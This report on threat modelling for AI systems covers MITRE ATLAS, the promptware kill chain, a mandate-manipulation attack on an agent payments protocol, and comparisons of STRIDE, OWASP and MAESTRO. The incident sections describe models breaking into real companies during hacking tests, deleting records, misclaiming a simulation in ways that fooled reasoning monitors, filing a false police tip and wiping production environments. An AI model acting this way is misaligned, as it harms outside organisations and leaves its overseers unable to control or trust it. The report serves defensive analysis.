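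MITRE ATT&CK already had entries for attackers' use of AI. One sub-technique, listed under obtaining capabilities, covers attackers who get access to an AI system. Its examples are GTG-1002 and the hacking group APT28, whose LAMEHUG malware can query a language model for commands while running on a victim's machine. The entry records that the attackers had access to AI, but not how much of the work they left to it. Another entry, *Query Public AI Services*, covers attackers who use language models for research, such as the group Kimsuky, which used them to identify think tanks and experts to target. MITRE notes that much of this activity happens where the target organisation can't see it.

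MITRE added the Mexican breach as a campaign in version 20. In its summary of the release, MITRE doesn't say whether any of the new AI techniques covers orchestration, so it is unclear whether the gap remains.

There is also a case for leaving the catalogue largely unchanged. Positive Technologies, a security vendor, points out in *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) that MITRE classifies behaviour, not tools, and argues that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions. Dragos likewise found that AI had produced no new techniques against industrial systems in the Mexican case. This argument largely holds for configuring an alarm, because a program that copies passwords out of memory looks much the same whether a person or a model started it. But a security team must also decide how quickly to respond to the alarm, which depends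 heavily on the speed of the attack. If an agent can go straight from a stolen password to the next machine, a procedure that gives an analyst until the next morning may be useless even though the alarm worked.

### ATLAS: a catalogue for attacks on AI

In the cases so far, attackers used AI against conventional networks. MITRE catalogues attacks on AI systems themselves separately, in ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). ATLAS grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft, MITRE and other organisations published in 2020.

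MITRE ATLAS includes case studies of attacks and has the same basic structure as ATT&CK. Its reconnaissance tactic, for example, links to the ATT&CK tactic of the same name but describes what an attacker would want to know about AI specifically, such as which models the victim uses, so that the attacker can tailor an attack to those models.

The early catalogue barely covered agents. In October 2025 MITRE added a group of agent techniques, developed with the security company Zenity. Some concern what an attacker can learn about an agent, such as its tools, the knowledge its developer built in and what triggers it to act. Others cover stealing credentials from an agent's settings, getting it to retrieve internal documents, and sending data out through its tools. MITRE also renamed an older technique, "LLM Plugin Compromise", as "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The new name fits better because an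 attacker can do harm with a tool that hasn't been compromised.

The last point matters for the attack in which a stranger uses an email to get the office assistant to forward a customer's contract. No weakness class described that attack well, but ATLAS has an entry for it, "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation". Zenity explains that the attacker gets the agent to put sensitive information into a tool's inputs, so that it leaves as part of an apparently legitimate action, such as sending an email or updating a customer record. A catalogue of techniques can include this attack because its entries describe what the attacker does and don't require a programming mistake.

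A catalogue can name an attack technique without providing a defence against it. MITRE D3FEND's *Machine Compromise* describes an ATLAS technique in which an attacker takes over a computer through an AI component on it, such as a local agent, and so gains that agent's permissions. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, links attacks to defences through the files, processes and other objects that both involve, but it doesn't yet link this technique to any defence.

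ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a MITRE centre that works with industry. By comparison, the main versions of ATT&CK in 2026 came out in April and October. ATLAS has also added a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones, which is useful because a long catalogue doesn't otherwise show which threats a team should deal with first.

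In February 2026, MITRE used ATLAS to investigate incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team coded the incidents into ATLAS techniques, diagrammed the flow of each attack, and used the diagrams to identify the "chokepoint techniques" on which attackers rely.

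Suppose three attacks on the office assistant begin with a poisoned email, an altered document and a malicious add-on, and all three end with the assistant sending a message to an outside address. A list of techniques would give four entries of equal standing. A drawing that connects the steps shows that a control on outgoing messages would interrupt all three attacks, while a better email filter would interrupt only one. The drawing uses the same catalogue entries but restores the connections between them, which is part of what Guru and colleagues found missing. It can reveal chokepoints only in the attacks that the team has studied, and the next attacker may find a way around them.

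### Seven stages for a malicious prompt

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, return to the older idea of an attack as a sequence of stages. They argue that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all term for attacks that now resemble malware. They define "promptware" as a text, image or audio input that exploits a language model to carry out malicious activity with the permissions of the surrounding application. The term excludes conventional exploits, such as memory corruption, even in software that contains a model.

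Their chain has seven stages. In the office assistant, an attack that used all of them would go roughly as follows:

1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the assistant's context, for instance in an email. This is the prompt injection itself.
2. Privilege escalation: the text jailbreaks the model or gets it to ignore the developer's restrictions. The attacker gains no new user account. The "privilege" is the model's willingness to use abilities it already has.
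3. Reconnaissance: the text has the model look at what it can reach, such as files, tools and other agents.
4. Persistence: the text gets itself stored somewhere from which it will return in later sessions.
5. Command and control: the assistant keeps fetching new instructions from a place that the attacker controls.
6. Lateral movement: the attack reaches other agents, applications or people, for example through the assistant's outgoing mail.
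7. Actions on objective: the assistant sends out the contract, or does whatever else the attacker wanted.

In the original kill chain, reconnaissance comes first, because people study a company before they attack it. Here it comes third, because the model does the reconnaissance by following the injected text, which it must read first. Someone who plants text on a public web page may not know which assistants will read it or what tools they have, so the text can instruct the model to examine its surroundings and choose the next step accordingly. An attacker who already knows the target can write all the steps in advance and skip this stage.

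Persistence is weaker when the attacker's text is in a stored document or an old email, which comes back only if the assistant happens to retrieve it, and stronger when the text is in the assistant's long-term memory, which comes back in every conversation, whatever the user asks. Command and control depends on one of these forms of persistence, because the assistant will not fetch further instructions if it no longer has the attacker's text. It also requires an application that can fetch outside content.

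Brodt and colleagues present the kill chain as an aid to structured thinking rather than a rigid taxonomy. They accept that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time.

### Thirty-six cases

To test whether real attacks follow the chain, Brodt and colleagues coded 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They give different totals for how many crossed at least four stages. The abstract has at least 21, while the introduction has 15, which is the number for 2025 and January 2026 alone. Their case-by-case coding yields 22. It also shows how unevenly the stages occur:

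| Stage | Cases, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Initial access | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | 1 |
| Persistence | 17 |
| Command and control | 2 |
| Lateral movement | 11 |
| Actions on objective | 36 |

No case had more than five stages. Reaching four is easier than it may seem, because nearly every case includes entry, escalation and a harmful result. The fourth stage is most often persistence, and a single email can count as both entry and persistence if it stays in a mailbox where the assistant may find it again.

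The coding of escalation is also generous. In three of the 22 cases, what is listed as privilege escalation is the product automatically retrieving the attacker's text or calling a tool, which is hard to see as getting a model to break a rule. Without those three entries, 19 cases would have four or more stages.

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have grown longer over time. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of twelve (58%) in 2024 and fifteen of twenty-one (71%) since. But three cases are a very small sample, and the rise after 2024 is modest. The collection also consists of prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers. Once researchers have shown that an assistant can leak data, they have a reason to show something more elaborate next time, so part of the trend may reflect what they chose to try.

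The cases show that the products have changed in ways that let attackers do more. Early cases mostly involved chatbots and search assistants, but seven of the twenty-one most recent involve coding assistants, which can run code and often have access to passwords and keys. In one demonstration, an injected prompt led GitHub Copilot to insert a back door into a software project, and the change passed human review.

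Some attacks stop using the language model partway through. Once injected text has made an agent run code on a computer, the attacker can install ordinary malware and control the machine through that. Brodt and colleagues don't count this as promptware command and control, which is one reason only two cases include it. In the first, from October 2024, researchers stored instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly check a web page for new orders. For an attack that switches to ordinary malware, a defender needs the promptware chain for the first part and ATT&CK for the rest.

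### How much the chain still helps

In the original kill chain, a working defence at any one stage is enough to stop an intrusion. This is only partly true of promptware, because entry and the final action are the only stages that all 36 cases share. A perfect defence against command and control would have affected two cases, and a perfect defence against reconnaissance would have affected one.

Attacks are difficult to stop at entry. Brodt and colleagues rate filters for injected text as easy to install but hard to maintain, because attackers keep finding new wordings. In a stronger design, the assistant commits to a plan based on the employee's request before it reads anything from outside. A stranger's email then can't add a new step, although it may still affect the content of a message the employee asked for. Attackers have responded with injections that wait for a later request from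 the user before they take effect. ATLAS now lists triggered injection as a separate technique.

Defences at the final action don't depend on recognising an attack. Running the agent's operations in an isolated environment limits the damage an attack can do, but it also removes useful functions. Asking the employee to confirm each outgoing message preserves those functions, but it causes delay and the employee may approve a bad message. Brodt and colleagues recommend defences at every stage, which makes sense because earlier defences can limit how long an attack lasts and how far it spreads. Their cases suggest that a team with limited time should start with the final action.

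Brodt and colleagues adapt the kill chain to AI, and Guru and colleagues find that the existing framework misses the behaviour that matters most, but they are largely describing different attacks. In promptware, an attacker takes control of someone else's AI system, and the defender often owns that system and can put controls between the stages. GTG-1002 ran its own agent against other people's networks. The victims had no access to the agent and could see only its effects, which looked like ordinary ATT&CK techniques.

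The two studies also overlap at the reconnaissance stage of promptware, where the model rather than the attacker chooses what happens next. This is close to the real-time decision-making that Guru and colleagues want to record. So far it appears in one of the 36 promptware cases and, at length, in one espionage campaign. These cases show that it can be done, and better records would help establish how common it is. MITRE does mention in its entry on GTG-1002 that the agents worked with "minimal human involvement", but only in the introductory description, so an analyst who searches the catalogue by technique will not find it.

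## Incident reports: breaches caused by AI agents and through AI tools

The GTG-1002 campaign relied heavily on an AI agent, but people planned it and chose its targets. In mid-2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, although nobody had intended to attack those organisations. Investigators can describe what happened in these cases much as they would for any other intrusion, but it is harder to say who attacked and why.

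### Tests that reached real companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. They then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this disclosure prompted it to review its own tests. It searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents, then in August found a fourth among runs the first search had missed. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

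Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can hack. The tester invents a target, hides a piece of secret text (the "flag") on one of its machines and asks the model to retrieve it. Anthropic analysed the incidents in more depth that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
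|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and got into a security company's database | Kept describing the internet as simulated |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
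| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

The immediate cause was the same each time. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left a connection open in the test environment, which the evaluation company Irregular had built. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products.

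Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the Hugging Face breach more of a containment story than an attacker story, and he takes the same view of Anthropic's incidents in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. Anthropic agrees that a properly isolated environment would have prevented all four. However, isolation is only part of the answer, since OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment. In other tests, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Many useful agents need to be online, so their developers also have to consider what the agents do there.

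The incidents also show a weakness in starting a threat model by asking what needs protecting, as teams usually do. In a test environment full of invented companies, a team would find almost nothing to protect. Anthropic acknowledges that such an environment can look low-risk for this reason, but concludes that a capable agent is a substantial threat even when it has no sensitive information to reach.

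### Filling in the usual fields

The Mythos 5 run is a good case for testing the fields of an ordinary incident report because Anthropic published its transcript. The model tried to get into a fictional company by publishing a malicious package for the company to install. It put the package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors that check new packages for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that vendor's live database.

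| Field | Possible entry | Problem with the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Claude Mythos 5 | Omits Anthropic, which wrote the prompt, and Irregular, which built the environment |
| Motive | To complete a test | Suggests an innocent mistake, which later evidence makes doubtful |
| Entry | The vendor's scanner installed the package | Omits the open connection through which the model left the test |
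| Technique | A malicious package, then leaked credentials | None |
| Objective | A flag on a fictional company's machine | Has no connection with the company that suffered the breach |

The technique is easy to record because its entry describes only what happened on the victim's systems. A defender can use the entry exactly as if a criminal had published the package.

The actor field is less useful here. Defenders normally record an actor because the same group may return with the same habits, as in the three-part campaign that Hutchins and colleagues studied. In this case, preventing a repeat depended mostly on the people who set up the test, and the actor field has no natural place for them.

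Companies often decide which attackers to worry about by considering what an attacker would want. This could mislead them, because this vendor had nothing that the model's task required. According to Anthropic, when the model published the package, it didn't know the company existed.

### The problem of motive

In July Anthropic explained the incidents mainly as operational failures, saying that the models had believed, arguably with good reason, that they were in a simulation and had attacked real systems by mistake. By September it had withdrawn that explanation, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

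When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the tool outputs from the incident one at a time, they judged 79% to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Some of this gap is expected, because the copies had not seen the earlier context, including the prompt that ruled out internet access. The comparison shows that the model could recognise the evidence, but it does not show that giving weight to the prompt was a mistake.

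A second experiment tests the July explanation more directly. Researchers went back to the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, added signs that the internet was real, and let it continue many times. The share of reruns in which the model noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued to act outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns, with or without the added signs. If a mistaken belief had been driving the behaviour, the signs should have made the attacks rarer.

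More explicit interventions worked better. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. When they also tried reminding the model that only systems named in the task were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. Developers should therefore not rely on limits stated only once, at the start of a run lasting many hours.

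These results are limited because the reruns began partway through a transcript that already contained bad behaviour, which may have encouraged more of it, and because Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders to classify the results. Anthropic was also investigating its own product. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate separately.

The other models seem to have gone wrong for different reasons. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The research model stopped on its own in the actual incident but continued the attack in most reruns, so Anthropic thinks the good outcome may have been luck. Listing "mistaken belief" as the motive in all three cases would hide these differences. They matter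 for prevention because Opus 4.7, for example, might have needed only a clear statement of what it was allowed to attack.

Anthropic tested monitors that check a model's written reasoning after the fact for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have failed to flag the Mythos 5 run, because the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation led them to classify its actions as harmless. New monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, and the filters on a publicly released model would have blocked all three of the incidents studied in depth.

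Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to hack anything. It also found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. But 30% is still high, and the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

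### Overstepping without breaking in

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) sorts a further set of cases into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

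In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model as writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". A public tip form has to accept messages from strangers, so there may have been no flaw to record and no unauthorised access to detect. The harm was the false statement itself. A threat model for an agent that can fill in forms should include this kind of harm, which a search for weaknesses in the police website would not find.

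### The Binance theft

Hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's own investigation had described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

The Binance hack involved one of the company's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that this tool was the only new element, rather than any AI the attacker had, and that the other steps needed no AI.

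If Segal is right, the classic aids remain useful for most of this attack. A defender can name the actor and the motive, and can address the human deception as before. The tool needs its own place in the threat model, covering what it can access and who can influence it. However, the number of new steps doesn't show how much they mattered. One hijacked tool could be merely convenient for the thieves or essential to the theft, and we can't tell which from Segal's argument.

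### Catalogues without an attacker

In *Signals in the Noise*, published four weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) considered how well methods for tracking human attackers would work on AI systems acting outside human control. From existing research and 14 interviews with practitioners, they concluded that the logic of ATT&CK carries over better than that of the kill chain. ATT&CK's techniques come from human intrusions, so analysts would need a new set for AI, but they could still sort observed behaviour by purpose into a searchable table. The kill chain depends on a sequence of steps that an autonomous system may not follow.

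An AI agent that already works inside an organisation has legitimate access, so it skips the stages of reconnaissance, resource development and initial access. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was doing a routine job when it chose to delete and rebuild the whole environment as the most efficient method, causing a 13-hour outage. An analyst could record the destructive action in a catalogue like ATT&CK, but nearly every stage of a kill chain would be empty.

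The later Mythos 5 case supports the argument less clearly. The model settled on its plan within its first 70 actions, took more than 1,300 further actions to get the package published, and then collected credentials and used them. These steps follow a recognisable sequence of preparation, delivery and exploitation. The kill chain's first stage, in which intruders choose and study a victim, does not fit because the model never chose the security vendor. ATT&CK has a smaller problem. It defines a tactic as the attacker's reason for acting, so for an agent without a hostile aim, an analyst would have to read the tactic as the function of a step.

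In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) objects that ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems, concentrates on malicious intent and largely leaves out failures without an attacker. His broader scheme has nine domains, including bias, unreliable outputs and gradual loss of accuracy, and he used it to classify all 133 incidents he took from the AI Incident Database. But it has no entry for an agent that exceeds its task. The Mythos 5 case would have to go under "misuse", though nobody misused the model, or under "unreliable outputs", which covers errors such as invented facts and sources.

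Some developers now treat the AI itself as a possible adversary in their threat models, as Anthropic did in a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its own models.

### The Agent Incident Registry

A registry can include incidents with no author if its makers treat who acted and how the event became known as separate questions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents one with 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and merged 115 duplicates. They required each record to have a retrievable source and a quotation supporting the claim, and set aside 52 leads that lacked such support.

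The registry covers events that involve something specific to agents, such as tools or delegated authority. It leaves out deepfakes, audits of biased output and jailbreaks that produce only text. For each event, Kumar and colleagues record whether the agent acted, was the target, or gave advice that a person acted on, and whether anyone suffered actual harm. They coded the harm as real when a coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite instructions not to make changes. They coded the event as a demonstration when researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, because no customer was known to have been harmed.

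| How the event became known | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt observed in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported by responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

Failures without an adversary therefore make up less than a fifth of the records but nearly half of those with actual harm. This doesn't show that they cause nearly half of all harm from agents, since such failures usually become public because something has gone wrong, while researchers report flaws to prevent harm. Still, the 92 records show that these failures happen and that a test suite should cover them. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. Every test involves an instruction planted by an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database unprompted.

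The registry's main group is the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. This share depends heavily on who publishes, and rises to 40% without the ten largest sources.

The figures for autonomy are even easier to misread. Autonomy may make agents more harmful, but these records don't establish that. In the main group, actual harm appears in 8% of records about assistants, 24% of those about semi-autonomous systems and 54% of those about fully autonomous ones. However, the records about assistants are mostly flaw reports and demonstrations, while many of those about fully autonomous systems are attacks and failures in real use. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue so that every group had the same mix of disclosure types, the shares were 42% for assistants, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous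 ones.

The registry also has gaps that limit its use for threat modelling. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not show whether a safeguard worked, and no record establishes how much access the agent's tools had. The search was in English. One person made or settled the initial labels, and a second reviewer could see those labels while checking them, so there is no measure of how often independent coders would agree. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

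### How often this happens

Incident counts are a poor guide to how often AI agents misbehave, as two figures for Anthropic's models illustrate. Anthropic's July review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In the UK institute's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43, or about one in five. The first figure covers many models and tests, most of which may have given the model little reason to go online, and the review missed a case. The second covers a broader range of misbehaviour by one model that was deliberately given internet access. Neither figure estimates how often an office assistant would misbehave with its normal safeguards on.

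Outside the laboratories, many cases probably go unnoticed. The two victims that Anthropic could initially reach had not detected the intrusions. One practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that security teams don't record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this makes no difference to the immediate job of stopping the attack.

A larger collection of incidents doesn't necessarily show how often agents misbehave. Bollinger and colleagues describe a project by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that examined more than 183,000 conversations with AI systems that users had shared publicly. It identified 698 incidents of apparent scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold. Models may have behaved worse, but people may also have used agents more or become keener to share strange conversations. To distinguish between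 these explanations, researchers would need to know how many agents were running, with what permissions, and how many of them did nothing wrong.

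## Comparisons: threat-modelling methods applied to the same AI system

Security specialists have built several new methods for anticipating threats to AI systems, mostly because they think the classic ones leave too much out. One way to check is to apply an old method and a new one to the same system. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond the Mandate* for a protocol that lets AI agents pay for things. They built a catalogue of 48 threats with MAESTRO, a newer method, and a tool that uses the older STRIDE method found 32 of them, fully or partly. MAESTRO's apparent advantage depends heavily on how they set up the comparison.

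### STRIDE with new meanings

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) makes the smallest change to the classic aids: it keeps STRIDE's six categories and gives each one an AI meaning, as follows. The right-hand column applies the scheme to the office assistant.

| STRIDE category | Meaning in STRIDE-AI | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating a model | A fake model service collects the staff's prompts |
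| Tampering | Poisoning the data or the model | Planted training examples change how the model treats certain emails |
| Repudiation | Losing track of where outputs come from | Nobody kept logs, so nobody can trace a harmful reply |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion (recovering training data by querying the model) | Repeated questions bring out personal details from the training data |
| Denial of service | Exhausting computing resources | Emails make each answer as expensive as possible |
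| Elevation of privilege | Bypassing the model's safety training | An email talks the assistant out of its restrictions |

The team marks the places where untrusted material reaches the model, goes through the six categories at each one, and draws the possible attacks as trees. It then rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplies the two, and treats a score of 20 or more as critical.

Some of the new meanings are narrower than the old ones. If a reply to one customer contains another's contract, that is information disclosure in the original scheme, but it is not model inversion, because the contract came from the document store rather than the training data. A team that replaced the old table with the new one could therefore miss threats it would previously have found, so using both makes more sense.

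New meanings also don't solve a problem with the data flow diagram, in which each element should have only one type. According to Bishop Fox's *Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE*, an AI agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once, and one process may treat it as a trusted insider while another has to treat it as a possibly malicious outsider. The office assistant runs as a process, stores memories, and becomes an outside actor when it writes to a supplier's assistant, so a team may have to draw it more than once.

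### The OWASP lists

OWASP, a non-profit community of security practitioners, publishes two lists of ten risks. It issued the current list for language-model applications in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list for agents in December 2025.

| No. | Language-model applications | Agentic applications |
|---|---|---|
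| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption (runaway costs) | Memory and context poisoning |
| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure communication between agents |
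| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in retrieval) | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the first list is for models used as a component of an application, and the second is for models that act, with tools and memory. Both lists apply to the office assistant. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give a real case for most of the agentic entries. Their case for goal hijack is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an assistant leak data without anyone noticing, much like the theft of the contract.

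Before 2026, OWASP's language-model list relied on practitioners' judgement. For the new edition, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. It gave the incident data a quarter of the weight and the practitioners' vote the rest. The two sometimes disagreed sharply, and prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases.

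That may be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overestimated the danger, or if the records described only the coding mistake at the end of an attack. Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, so it rose from ninth place to seventh. ReversingLabs reports that the incidents came partly from a database of AI harms, which presumably holds more wrong answers than a vulnerability database does. The ranking is a reasonable starting point, but a company shouldn't treat it as a measurement of its own risks.

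### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang (2025) published MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. He considers STRIDE a good starting point, but says it works poorly for agents that behave unpredictably, pursue the wrong goal or collude with one another. A team using MAESTRO divides the system into seven layers and looks for threats in each. The examples below are illustrative.

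| Layer | In the office assistant | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | An email's wording sways the model's decision |
| 2. Data operations | The document store and search | Someone steals the stored documents |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The code that turns outputs into tool calls | A library in the toolkit contains a back door |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers | An intruder moves from this server to others |
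| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and monitors | Someone feeds the monitor false data to hide a theft |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access rules and any AI security tools | Poisoned data teaches an AI mail filter to let attacks through |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, other companies' agents, add-on markets | An impostor poses as a supplier's agent |

Huang also wants teams to consider how the layers interact. Suppose someone alters a document in layer 2. The model in layer 1 processes it and outputs an instruction to send a contract, the framework in layer 3 turns the instruction into a valid tool call, and an outside agent in layer 7 receives the message. The logs in layer 5 show an ordinary email. Specialists who each checked one layer might find nothing wrong.

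Assigning such a threat to a layer takes some judgement. Aviv and colleagues put poisoned context in layer 1, because the attack exploits the model's response, even though the poison arrives through product data or tool results. They put a malicious tool description in layer 7. Another team could reasonably decide differently, so the layers are more useful for prompting ideas than for counting threats.

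The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2*, released for open review in June 2026, also revises the layers. It has ten in three domains, including layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity that cut across the others.

In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) used MAESTRO's original seven layers to analyse an agent that monitors a computer network. They then attacked the agent by replaying network traffic to overload it and, separately, by altering the log file it used as memory. Both attacks slowed its updates and increased its computing load. Zambare and colleagues take this as evidence that MAESTRO works in practice and call STRIDE inadequate for such systems. However, the attacks were denial of service and tampering, two of STRIDE's original six categories.

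### One assistant, four methods

The next table shows where five threats to the office assistant would most naturally go. Its entries are a matter of judgement too.

| Threat | Original STRIDE | STRIDE-AI | OWASP lists | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email gets the assistant to send out a contract | Information disclosure | Safety bypass | Prompt injection, goal hijack | Goal manipulation (layer 7) |
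| Someone alters a price list that the assistant retrieves | Tampering | Data poisoning | Memory and context poisoning | Data operations (layer 2) |
| The assistant sends a contract to the wrong customer unprompted | Information disclosure | No clear entry | Excessive agency, misinformation | Agent unpredictability (a general concern) |
| An employee approves a harmful message because the assistant explains it well | No clear entry | No clear entry | Human-agent trust exploitation | Over-reliance (layer 7), loosely |
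| An intruder alters the logs to hide a theft | Tampering, repudiation | Loss of provenance | No clear entry | Poisoned monitoring data (layer 5) |

The original STRIDE does rather well here, partly because its categories are broad. But a team may not think of a threat just because a category covers it. "Information disclosure" might bring to mind a stolen password long before an assistant that misreads a customer's name. "Human-agent trust exploitation" practically describes the threat. With such specific entries, though, a team may stop looking once it has gone through all ten.

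### The payments protocol

Aviv and colleagues tested whether a STRIDE analysis actually produces the threats. They used Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), under which a shopping agent buys things on a user's behalf. The user gives approval through a *mandate*, a digitally signed record of what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. Since version 0.2 (April 2026), a user can sign a set of limits and leave, and the agent then signs the purchase itself.

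The signatures protect a mandate from later changes. They don't protect what the agent reads before it writes the mandate. In one of the attacks that Aviv and colleagues demonstrated, a user wants a camera for at most $50:

1. An update has loosened the instructions of the sub-agent that checks mandates against the user's request. It now accepts deviations that the context seems to justify.
2. A dishonest merchant's catalogue says that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of headroom.
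3. The merchant's quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee.
4. The shopping agent writes a mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who receives the money. The checking sub-agent raises no warning, so the user signs.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the camera, and every signature is valid.

Aviv and colleagues divided a transaction into five phases and identified five ways of deploying the protocol, such as through a marketplace or with tools that the buyer and seller share. They used MAESTRO to consider four kinds of attacker, 11 places to attack, 18 capabilities and six goals. This produced a catalogue of 48 threats, eight of which scored as high risk in at least one deployment.

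The comparison used STRIDE-GPT, a tool in which a language model writes a STRIDE analysis from a description of a system. It was run once for each deployment, using GPT-5.3, with MAESTRO's terms and the catalogue's threats kept out of the descriptions. The five runs produced 124 rows, each describing a threat.

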